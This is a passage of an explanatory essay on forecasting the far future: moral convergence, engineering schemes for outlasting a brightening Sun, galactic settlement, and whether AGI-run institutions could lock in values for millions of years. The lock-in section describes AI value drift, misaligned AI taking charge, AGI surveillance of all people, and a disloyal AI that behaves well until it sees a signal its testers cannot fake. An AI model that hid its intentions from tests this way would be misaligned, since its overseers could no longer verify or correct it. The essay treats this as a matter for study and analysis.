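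Today's societies agree on a good deal, such as the value of health and wealth, and many moral disputes are really about facts. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support better hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of uniform bliss that the second finds almost worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had much chance to diverge, just as two people who start together must still be close after each walks ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

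Past moral progress is also weak evidence for moral convergence. People with modern values will approve of the changes that produced those values, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy, whether or not those changes were movement towards the truth. Different values might have spread if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once machines do the work. Many reforms came about because the victims organised and protested, which some victims, such as farmed chickens, cannot do.

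Two further hopes depend on advanced AI. Wise artificial advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, and extreme wealth could leave people with more to spend on others after satisfying their own wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that both would help. But people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, or ignore advice that seems alien to them. Wealth also has not made today's richest people especially generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about 6 per cent of that income, or $50 billion.

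The main argument against convergence is that it may not happen whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct values may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to follow them. Some realists reply that sincere moral belief always motivates, but then people might avoid learning moral truths if acting on them would mean giving up too much. If realism is false, people with different starting points and ways of reflecting would probably reach different conclusions. Even two people who both decided to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

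This argument is strong largely because the agreement has to be so exact. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will achieve at least half the value of the best future it could feasibly reach. They think only a narrow range of futures qualifies, so small disagreements matter a great deal. Forecasting doesn't require such close agreement. A prediction that every advanced society will eventually reject slavery would be useful even if those societies agreed about little else. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not rule out such partial convergence, but their doubts about past progress apply to it too.

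### Competing outlines of the future

The limits on energy apply whatever values prevail. If natural selection decides how resources are used within those limits, most go to whoever is best at acquiring and keeping them, and populations tend to grow until little is left for anything else. If moral convergence decides it, societies with different origins come to use their resources for similar ends, and might leave some unused if that fit their values.

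Natural selection and moral convergence can each block the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that evolutionary forces could determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view, since agreeing on a goal doesn't ensure that people can act on it together. Conversely, a society that agreed to limit reproduction and could enforce the limit would remove one of the conditions for selection.

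The two might also reinforce each other. People who care about future generations as much as their own may save more, so their share of wealth would rise. If their wealth grew 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, their share could grow from a millionth to half in about 1,400 years. But selfish people and fanatics can be patient too, so this process favours long-term planning without favouring any particular purpose.

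A forecaster can infer less from moral convergence, even if it is certain, than from natural selection. Selection at least suggests that whatever is good at spreading will become common. To predict which values everyone will share, a forecaster would have to work out now what better thinkers will conclude later, and Popper's objection does apply to that.

Birth rates may eventually provide some evidence about selection. If they recover over the next few thousand years, mainly because children of large families have large families themselves, Darwin and Bostrom will have been right about the direction of change. If they stay low for tens of thousands of years without anyone enforcing a limit, one of the conditions for selection will probably have failed.

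## Engineering proposals for outlasting a habitable Earth

In climate models, plant life on Earth ends between several hundred million and 1.9 billion years from now. This is a deadline only for a civilisation that stays on Earth without changing the planet's circumstances.

To keep sunlight at today's level, a civilisation would have to block a share of it that grows by about 8.4 percentage points per billion years, according to the formula for the Sun's brightness. The share is 0.8 per cent after 100 Myr, 8.4 per cent after 1 Gyr and 17 per cent after 2 Gyr, when the Sun will be 20 per cent brighter. Blocking this much sunlight would counter both overheating and carbon dioxide starvation, although volcanoes would still emit less carbon dioxide as the Earth's interior cooled.

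### Sunshades

The obvious place for a shade is L1, a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, where an object can keep pace with the Earth as it orbits the Sun. Sunlight pushes on the shade, so a very light one must sit closer to the Sun to stay in balance, and it must then be larger to cover the same part of the Sun's disc. *Transit Detection of a "Starshade" at the Inner Lagrange Point* (Gaidos, 2017) finds that the total mass is lowest when the shade is about 1.6 times as far from the Earth as L1. A solid disc there would have to be about 9,000 km across, nearly three-quarters of the Earth's width, to block 17 per cent of the light.

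The mass a sunshade needs depends on how hard sunlight pushes on it. Light exerts much less force on a screen that bends it just enough to miss the Earth than on one that absorbs it. For a shade that blocks 30 per cent of sunlight, Gaidos calculates a minimum mass of between 50 million and 2.5 billion tonnes, or one to 50 times that of the small asteroid Itokawa.

Keeping a shade in place may be harder than building it. Objects near L1 drift away unless something steers them back. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed a cloud of small spacecraft that would block 1.8 per cent of sunlight, enough to offset the next 215 Myr of brightening. But Goldblatt and Watson (2012) point out in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that each spacecraft would probably last only decades. If they lasted 50 years, the whole cloud would need replacing more than 4 million times over those 215 Myr. In *Starshades as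 technosignatures in direct imaging phase curves*, Skoglund and Mustill (2025) prefer a heavier shade that could better withstand collisions, and assume that future technology could hold it steady.

Most engineers who work on sunshades want to counter today's global warming, which requires a much smaller reduction in sunlight than offsetting the Sun's gradual brightening would. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (2021) estimated that the necessary technology was achievable within 10 to 15 years. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026) still presented a conceptual design, and examined the trade-off between saving mass and using a material that engineers know how to work with.

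Losing a shade also becomes more dangerous as the Sun brightens. If one failed 100 Myr from now, the Earth would warm by only 1 or 2 °C. If it failed after 2 Gyr with carbon dioxide at 400 ppm, the average temperature would rise towards the 75 °C that Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model gives for an unshaded planet. The carbon dioxide thermostat would respond far too slowly to help.

### Moving the Earth

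A civilisation could instead move the Earth away from the Sun. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so the Earth's orbit would have to widen by about 5 per cent (7 million km) to offset a 10 per cent brighter Sun, and by about 10 per cent (14 million km) for a 20 per cent brighter one. Over the next 100 Myr it would have to widen by only 630,000 km, or about 6 metres a year.

*Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes a way to move the Earth away from the Sun using a large asteroid or an icy body from the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune. The object passes just in front of the Earth, and its gravity pulls the planet forward along its orbit. This transfers energy and momentum from the object to the Earth, which widens the Earth's orbit. On its way out, the object passes Jupiter and regains the energy it lost, so the scheme in effect transfers energy from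 Jupiter to the Earth. The object then travels far beyond the planets, where small changes of course can time its return. Jupiter is so massive that widening the Earth's orbit by 50 per cent would shrink Jupiter's by only about 0.5 per cent.

That larger move would keep sunlight roughly constant for most of the Sun's remaining life. It would take about a million passes, one every 6,000 years on average. Each pass would widen the orbit by roughly 55 km at first, so about 11,000 passes would be enough for the next 100 Myr. Steering the object would take at least 10²³ joules per pass, or about 170 years of humanity's present energy use. Spread over the 6,000 years between passes, that is about 3 per cent of present use.

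Korycansky and colleagues warn that a collision with an object 100 km across would sterilise the Earth, at least down to the level of bacteria. The object would approach at about 40 km per second and pass some 3,600 km above the ground, a distance it would cover in 90 seconds. To keep the total risk over 11,000 passes below 1 per cent, the chance of a collision on each pass would have to be less than about one in a million. Even on successful passes, the object would raise tides with about ten times the Moon's force, and the Earth would probably lose the Moon unless extra passes steered the Moon along with it.

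In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) proposes replacing the asteroid with a continuous beam of oxygen taken from Jupiter. A stray beam would spread over 1,000 km and do little harm, but widening Earth's orbit by 20 per cent over 100 million years would require 120,000 tonnes of oxygen per second.

Goldblatt and Watson favour moving the Earth over shading it, partly because they think moving it needs no continual maintenance. A pass every few thousand years is arguably a form of maintenance, but if a civilisation stopped the passes, the Earth would stay in its new orbit and warm slowly as the Sun brightened. Abandoning a sunshade would remove all its protection at once.

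### Changing the Sun

Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, orbit changes, reflective particles in the stratosphere, and *star-lifting* (removing material from the Sun). They cite other people's proposals rather than designing their own. Goldblatt and Watson consider stratospheric particles useful only as a quick fix, because the Sun's brightening is permanent.

A lighter star burns its fuel more slowly. Harry simulated a Sun that loses 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, about 13 per cent of its mass over 5.1 Gyr. In the simulation, the Earth stays within the zone where liquid water is possible for another 9.2 Gyr, compared with 1.7 Gyr if nobody intervenes. Removing the mass would take about 1 per cent of the Sun's total power output, or roughly 200 billion times the power humanity uses today.

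### What physics permits and what people can build

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) discuss *exploratory engineering*, the study of machines that known physics allows and that people might plausibly build one day. They concede that showing a machine is physically possible is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it.

None of the proposals for the Earth breaks a known physical law, but they differ in how much of the work anyone has demonstrated. Space agencies routinely use planets' gravity to speed up spacecraft, and they have stationed spacecraft near L1 and deflected an asteroid. Korycansky and colleagues therefore had some grounds for calling their scheme "almost alarmingly feasible" and only "moderately beyond current technical capabilities". Nobody has removed material from a star, or shown that a machine or the organisation maintaining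 it can keep working for even 1 Myr. Harry assumes that the systems could be maintained and leaves the method to later research.

### Crossing the galaxy

A civilisation that settled other star systems would not depend on the Earth or the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending self-replicating probes, machines that use local materials to build copies of themselves and anything else their designers want. They suggest that the part that does the copying could weigh 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

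To power the launches, automated factories would take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. If each set of collectors powered the construction of the next, the work would take 31 years. Six hours of the collectors' output could then launch two probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies, at 80 per cent of the speed of light. With 500-tonne replicators, the same project would take 11,400 years.

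Settling our own galaxy could proceed much more slowly and still finish well within 100 Myr. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, a 500-tonne replicator that travels at 10 per cent of light speed and stops at its destination has a launch mass of about 1,600 tonnes, including fusion fuel and equipment. Accelerating that mass takes slightly more energy than humanity uses in a year. At 1 per cent of light speed, the launch mass is about 560 tonnes, and accelerating it takes about as much energy as humanity uses in a day and a half.

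The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a direct crossing takes 10 Myr at 1 per cent of light speed and 1 Myr at 10 per cent. Settlers would more likely stop along the way. The table assumes 10,000 hops of 10 light-years each, with a pause after every hop to build the next ship.

| Pause after each hop | Crossing time at 1% of light speed | At 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 Myr | 1 Myr |
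| 1,000 years | 20 Myr | 11 Myr |
| 10,000 years | 110 Myr | 101 Myr |

If settlers pause for a long time at each system before launching new ships, the ships' speed hardly affects how long it takes to settle the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an earlier estimate of 50 Myr to 1 Gyr for settling the whole galactic disc, so 100 Myr might or might not be enough.

### Why it might not happen

The machines might not be reliable enough. A 10-light-year hop at 1 per cent of light speed lasts 1,000 years, after which the ship must slow down, find materials and build an industry with no help from home. If one ship in ten succeeds, expansion can continue as long as each settlement launches more than ten on average. But extra ships do not help if they all share the same fault. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit on automation or on how long machines can last.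 They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. Dust is a smaller problem at the speeds in the table, because a slower collision releases far less energy.

Human passengers would make the task much harder. Harry points out that their ship would need artificial sunlight, farms, a stable ecology and almost perfect recycling. A habitat that lost 0.1 per cent of its water each year would have 37 per cent left after 1,000 years and practically none after 10,000. Ships might carry frozen passengers or embryos instead, if biotechnology allowed it. Harry considers habitats within the solar system more practical, because their inhabitants could get spare materials nearby.

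It is also unclear why anyone would go. Interstellar settlement would bring the home civilisation no economic benefit for many generations, and Harry warns that the settlers' descendants might come back as conquerors. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that expansion doesn't require everyone to want it. A religious group, a persecuted minority or a few enthusiasts could start it once the cost was low enough, unless someone stopped them. This is a good reason to doubt that every group would stay at home, but only if small groups could afford the trip. Ćirković notes in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that even the keenest supporters of expansion by self-replicating probes do not claim that civilisations must choose it.

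The apparent absence of aliens is some evidence that settlement is harder than it looks. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare, or none has expanded in a way we have noticed.

### Safer descendants, stranger descendants

Dispersal could make the survival of at least one branch of Earth-originating civilisation much easier to forecast. Suppose that each settlement has a yearly chance d of dying out and a yearly chance f of founding another. If f is larger than d, the settlements fail independently and there is always room to spread, the chance that n settlements and all their descendants eventually die out is

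(d/f)ⁿ

If settlements last 10,000 years on average and each founds a new one every 5,000 years, d/f is one half. A civilisation with one settlement then has an even chance of lasting indefinitely. With ten settlements, the chance of eventual extinction falls to about 1 in 1,000, and with 20 to about one in a million. A single society with the same yearly risk and no offshoots would have only an e^(−10,000) chance of lasting 100 Myr.

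Distance makes many disasters independent, since an exploding star or a local war would harm only nearby settlements. It offers less protection against a weapon that copies itself and travels as fast as the settlers do. Harry argues that dispersal is dangerous overall because astronomical disasters are predictable, unlike the behaviour of distant civilisations. This is a serious worry for the people who stay at home, although some descendants would still survive if one branch destroyed another.

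The character of these descendants would be much harder to forecast. Settlements 1,000 light-years apart would wait 2,000 years for a reply to a message, and those on opposite sides of the galaxy would wait 200,000. No central government could respond to events over such distances, and a reform begun in one system might reach the others long after conditions there had changed. A guest on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggests that people might therefore want to settle some questions for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet.

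The overall mix of societies could still be predictable. Among 1,000 independent copies of the toy society that switches at equal rates between forms A and B, the share in form A at a distant date would probably be between 47 and 53 per cent. Making this forecast for real settlements would require knowing the switching rates and whether one form founds more settlements than the other. Robin Hanson has argued that settlers spreading in short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion, with little concern for the resources they left behind.

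Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason to expect less divergence. If the original civilisation sent probes directly to distant targets, at most two rounds of settlement would separate it from any colony, leaving few opportunities for values to change. If each founding had a 1 per cent chance of altering some basic value, 98 per cent of settlements would still have the original value after two rounds, but practically none would after 10,000 short hops.

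This calculation covers only changes that happen when a settlement is founded. To stay alike for 100 Myr, settlements would also have to resist change afterwards, without frequent contact to correct one another. Designing them alike would also be risky, because a flaw in the common design could destroy them all, however far apart they were.

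## Whether values and institutions could be locked in for millions of years

Settlements scattered across the galaxy could stay alike for 100 Myr only if something held their goals steady throughout. Nothing people have built has done this for anywhere near that long. Even the Catholic Church has lasted only about 2,000 years, one fifty-thousandth of that time, and its teachings have changed along the way.

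*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that future institutions could do far better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which they mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They then ask what people could build with it. Their argument has three steps:

- People could store a detailed specification of almost any goals without losing any of it.
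- They could build institutions out of AGI systems that would pursue those goals competently and faithfully.
- If such an institution started with uncontested military and economic power over the whole civilisation, it could fend off disruption for at least millions of years. The three authors call this a *dominant institution*.

The paper addresses whether lock-in would be feasible, with little on how likely anyone is to attempt it. It treats the steps about storage and disruption as solid. It presents the claim that AGI systems would stay faithful with less confidence, because its analysis cannot identify and rule out every way in which a system's goals might change.

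In "AGI and Lock-In", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since this would require no growth or new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. They give no separate figure for 100 million years.

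### What counts as locked in

Under one definition, a feature of the world is locked in once the number of likely long-run outcomes for it has fallen sharply. Human extinction would be one example, and another would be colony ships leaving in every direction, if no government could ever reunite the colonists. A locked-in feature can still change. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives the example of a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

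Ord had earlier defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation become almost impossible to change, which leaves unclear who must be unable to change them. A dictator who could free everyone tomorrow, but certainly never will, has locked in the dictatorship on the newer definition but arguably not on Ord's. The newer definition also has a drawback, which those who proposed it admit. It does not distinguish a tyrant's whim from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. This hardly matters for forecasting, because both are equally predictable.

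### Storing goals

Writing allowed people to influence distant generations, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a technology they had never heard of. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AGI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

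Computer memory occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest form of *error correction* is to store each bit several times and regularly reset all the copies to whatever the majority show. In a discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage this would need over a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day, a rate for ordinary computer memory, and that the computer resets the copies daily. For a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, this gives:

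| Copies of each bit | Result after 1 Gyr |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99% of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 2 million bits are wrong |
| 5 | 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Engineers would have to keep replacing the hardware, so these figures assume a working civilisation.

Error correction inside one computer is useless if a fire destroys the computer, so an institution would also keep copies in different places. Suppose it has six copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and replaces the failed ones at the end of each year. The chance of all six failing in the same year is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, and the chance of this happening within 100 million years is about 1 in 10,000.

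The result depends on the word "independent". If n copies each fail with probability q, and some single cause destroys all of them with probability c, the yearly chance of total loss is about

qⁿ + c

If c, the yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy, is 1 in a million, the institution can expect to lose everything about once per Myr, a million times as often as before, and has practically no chance of lasting 100 Myr. Adding more copies to the original six makes no difference. An even chance of lasting that long would again require a yearly risk of no more than about 7 in a billion. A war, a saboteur or a faulty update sent to every site could destroy every copy, and no digital archive is old enough to show that such events are that rare.

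Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that only small hardware faults can fairly be assumed to be independent of each other. They conclude that redundancy would leave an institution vulnerable only to worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action, which they try to deal with in the rest of their argument.

Trammell also wondered whether so much duplication would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its rivals. Five copies of each bit at each of five sites would take up 25 times the space of the original. Finnveden replied that the institution would need this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

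### Keeping AI systems faithful

Rulers have always relied on other people to carry out their wishes, and those people have wishes of their own. AGI systems could do the work instead if engineers solved the *alignment problem*, the problem of how to give AI systems the intended goals. Engineers have not solved it, and today's AI systems sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could lock in a set of values now, but much weaker evidence about what people could do after decades of further research.

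A dominant institution would also face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability. Without competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's internal workings in great detail before using it. It might also tolerate small errors, since founders who cared about their values might prefer a single imperfect handover to AI over an endless series of them between human generations.

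If alignment turns out to be impossible, the three authors think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than human politics is to continue as before. They don't discuss whether those systems could keep their own goals stable.

Even a system that starts with the right goals might not keep them. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its programs correctly, but a program that learns will change while running correctly. If an AGI system kept its goals in a separate file, learning would not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience can alter. AGI may work the same way, in which case its goals could change without anyone intending it (*value drift*).

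*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several defences against drift. The institution could regularly restart its AI systems from saved versions. Before an important decision, it could start several copies of an original system, brief each one differently and let them debate. If a job required a system with years of experience, less experienced systems, which would have had fewer chances to drift, could supervise it. For other decisions, several systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote.

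Voting works well against random drift. If each of five systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But similar systems have similar weaknesses, and if one case in 1,000 involves an argument that fools all five, the majority will be wrong about 100 times as often.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. For example, a civilisation might lock in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems might then find a method that seems more efficient. The AI's reasoning is mistaken, but most of the civilisation's minds share a flaw that makes it convincing, so they adopt the method and end up producing something other than pleasure. Finnveden replied that a very cautious institution could forbid its AI systems to do anything resembling philosophy,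 but he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could ban philosophy without also holding back technology, because working out how to use an invention safely often raises philosophical questions.

Dai also argued that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much value it would destroy. If the only reliable method destroyed 99 per cent of the value a civilisation could achieve, few people would want to use it.

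Testers at least as capable as an AI system could test its loyalty with simulated crises that it couldn't tell from real ones. But a disloyal system might wait to act until it saw a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. To catch such a system, they would need to read its intentions from its internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote the resources could eventually develop AGI transparent enough for this.

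### Does everything rot?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last for ever in principle, but in practice it "consistently rots".

Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* compares the decay of institutions to the decay of software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, parts that were separate come to depend on one another. Each change becomes harder, and eventually someone writes a new program from scratch. Laws become tangled in a similar way, and by the sixth century Roman law was so tangled that the emperor Justinian had it reorganised. Hanson suggests that a world government might decay too, and that it could remove one of the main sources of renewal by weakening competition.

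Brian Tomasik shares this doubt. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he agrees that agents with goals have a strong incentive to protect those goals from change, but thinks doing so would be very hard in complex systems, especially chaotic ones.

Software rots mainly because people alter it to suit a changing world. An unaltered program running on identical hardware will behave as it always did. An institution could therefore avoid rot by restoring its saved versions, but those versions would contain no information about what had happened since they were saved. They would have to learn it, and learning causes drift. The more an institution needs to adapt to survive, the stronger Hanson's objection becomes.

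### Why past regimes fell

Most past states lasted a few centuries at best. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the main reasons those states fell, so this record may be weaker evidence against institutions that last for millions of years than it seems.

Outsiders conquered many past regimes. Spain and its local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century, and Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", fell after 12 years when it lost a world war. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime just by existing. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". A single world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth.

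Rulers also die. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one, and built monuments with names meaning that they would last for ever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and people demolished many of the monuments. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg estimated that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power for only four more years, which suggests that most would soon have lost power for other reasons. AGI systems need not age, and a system with copies in many places would also survive accidents and assassins.

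New technology has changed people's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end at *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. They might stop mattering sooner, since a new invention is unlikely to help a powerless group overtake an institution that controls nearly everything. Even then, an institution committed to staying in power, obeying its people and leaving their beliefs alone would have to give up one of those commitments if a new technology led people to want a different government.

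Finally, many states have fallen to coups and revolutions, often because soldiers and police joined in or stood aside. AGI soldiers that shared the institution's goals would do neither, and without their help rebels would have little chance against a much stronger state.

A list of past causes of failure can't include those unique to an AGI-run institution. Even a small remaining risk matters over such long periods. The empires in Ciliberti's data had a yearly risk of ending of about 1 in 300. Suppose AGI removed 99.9 per cent of that risk, leaving 1 in 300,000. The institution would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only a 4 per cent chance of lasting 1 Myr and practically none of lasting 100 Myr. For an even chance of lasting 100 Myr, AGI would have to remove all but about two-millionths of the original risk.

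### Disasters, rebels and aliens

Natural disasters threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which would block sunlight for years and kill the plants that people and animals depend on. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored fuel could wait until the dust settled. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing an unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, the expected number of such disasters in 100 Myr is 100. An AGI-run civilisation would have to be about 140 times less vulnerable to have an even chance of avoiding them all. That may be realistic for machines that need neither food nor sunlight, but nobody has tested it.

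A dominant institution could also watch for rebels. As an extreme case, the three authors imagine one AGI system watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain has cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, it would fall 1,000-fold in 12 to 39 years, bringing the cost of watching everyone below 1 per cent of today's output. The trend might not last that long, because current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

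The paper suggests that an institution would probably not need so much surveillance. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for parts of space the institution did not control. Its conclusions are least certain on computer security. If one institution ran everything, a single successful attack might do damage worldwide, and extra copies can't prevent that kind of shared failure.

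Aliens are the main exception to the argument, because they could be at least as powerful as the institution when the two first met. "AGI and Lock-in" estimates that this meeting is probably billions of years away, and Hanson expects it in roughly a billion years. Either estimate would put it beyond the next several hundred million years, though both rely on models of civilisations that nobody has seen.

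### A society that stands still

The easiest way to keep values fixed is to stop learning. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that halts progress in philosophy, technology and, if necessary, society as a whole, so that it never meets a situation where its original values don't determine what to do. Its AI systems would then have little left to learn and few reasons to drift from those values.

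A society that stopped developing before it could leave or protect the planet would die when the brightening Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, though not within the next 100 Myr. A society could avoid this by learning to travel through space before it stopped developing, although the extra research would give its values more time to change. It might need to settle only a few nearby star systems to survive, and messages between them would take a few years. A society that never learned anything new would also have trouble with any other danger it had not prepared for.

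### If no single institution wins

Most of this argument assumes a dominant institution, and the world may never have one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he conceded that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and relied on informal notes by Riedel. He thought technology could end ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and much of the disorder that rulers can't control. Competition between societies seemed harder to eliminate, because however well a government controls its own people, another government can attack it.

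Karnofsky suggested three ways in which competition might end. The first society to automate research could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, its result might still be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings filling the galaxy, much as the argument from natural selection implies. Karnofsky's remaining possibility was that the world would stay unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way.

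MacAskill discusses the possibility that defence might become easier than attack, which scholars of international relations call *defence dominance*. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, there would be no new methods of attack left to invent. If each star system could then hold off any attacker, whoever first claimed a system could keep it indefinitely. Star systems might initially be divided by a race, an auction or some agreed rule, and that division would shape who held power for as long as defenders kept their advantage. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also includes the distribution of resources among the things that might be locked in this century.

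Rival countries could also sign treaties that AGI systems enforced. Each country would need to check that the other's military and police AI had the goal of upholding the treaty, which would require much better methods for identifying an AI system's goals than exist today.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

Values could also persist without an institution devoted to preserving them. MacAskill gives several ways this could happen, all of which depend on technology that AGI might help people develop.

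People who never died could stay in power for ever. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer and filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. Hanson replies that people change their values over a normal lifetime, so living longer would give them more time to change.

But people might learn to edit their own minds. Religious believers could make themselves incapable of doubt, and party members could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make similar edits, such as giving themselves an unshakeable disgust for views their community considers wicked. Someone who had removed the ability to change their mind would not drift as Hanson describes, unless the editing went wrong.

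Mortal people could get a similar result by designing their successors. Most new minds might be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would need little surveillance if every subject had been designed to approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, designing successors could remove a source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral views change in the same way, they might stop changing once each generation could choose the views of the next.

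These mechanisms preserve the values of individuals, but a civilisation of immortal people with fixed, conflicting values could still change its laws and leaders constantly. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's values would need to know which of them would gain power.

### From ten years to 100 million

Permanent lock-in could be achieved in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can expect to stay in power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this process can sustain itself "lock-in escape velocity". It might come well before anyone knows how to build an institution that lasts for ever.

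Rulers could have short-term reasons to lock in their institutions. AGI might speed up politics and war as well as research, so that one year brought as much upheaval as many do now. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that leaders who only wanted to live out their natural lives in safety might then need far more stable institutions than any today. Once they had built those, making them last 100 times longer might not take many more resources.

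MacAskill's example takes 24 periods to pass 100 Myr, if each is twice as long as the one before. The chance of getting through all of them depends on the chance of failure in each:

| Chance of failure in each period | Chance of lasting 100 Myr |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 8% |
| 1% every time | 79% |
| 10% at first, then halving each time | 81% |

Even in the top row, the institution has to become safer every year. If the risk per period stays at 10 per cent, the yearly risk halves each time the period doubles, falling to about 1 in 800 million in the last period. The institution would need to keep finding and removing dangers, including ones that might take millions of years to appear.

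### Is lock-in inevitable?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. Even if that chance were only 1 in a million, it would almost certainly happen within 100 million years. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that wants lock-in might need to succeed only once, while an open society has to keep avoiding it.

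This reasoning is sound if p doesn't fall too quickly. If p starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the society has almost a one in four chance of never being locked in. But something would have to make p fall and keep it low. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if stable states became permanently very unlikely, society would already have stabilised itself to some extent.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill recommends a mild version of this, in which humanity keeps its options open for centuries while people work out which values are best. Hanson warns that any authority strong enough to limit competition during such a period might impose the permanent rule it was supposed to prevent.

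The stable state must also be permanent. Suppose a society has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of entering a stable state and a 1 in a million chance per year of leaving it. It would spend 99 per cent of its time in one stable state or another, but over 100 Myr it would pass through about 100 of them. A forecaster could predict that society would be stable at almost any given date without knowing which values it would have.

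The argument also doesn't favour any particular stable state. Extinction is one of them, and if it is three times as likely each year as lock-in, three-quarters of civilisations will die out before locking in anything else. The argument gives people who believe in permanent unpredictability a good reason to explain what would keep the yearly chance of lock-in near zero. But it doesn't show that a living civilisation could ever enter a permanent state. That depends on whether AGI systems can keep their goals.

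### How much could be settled this century?

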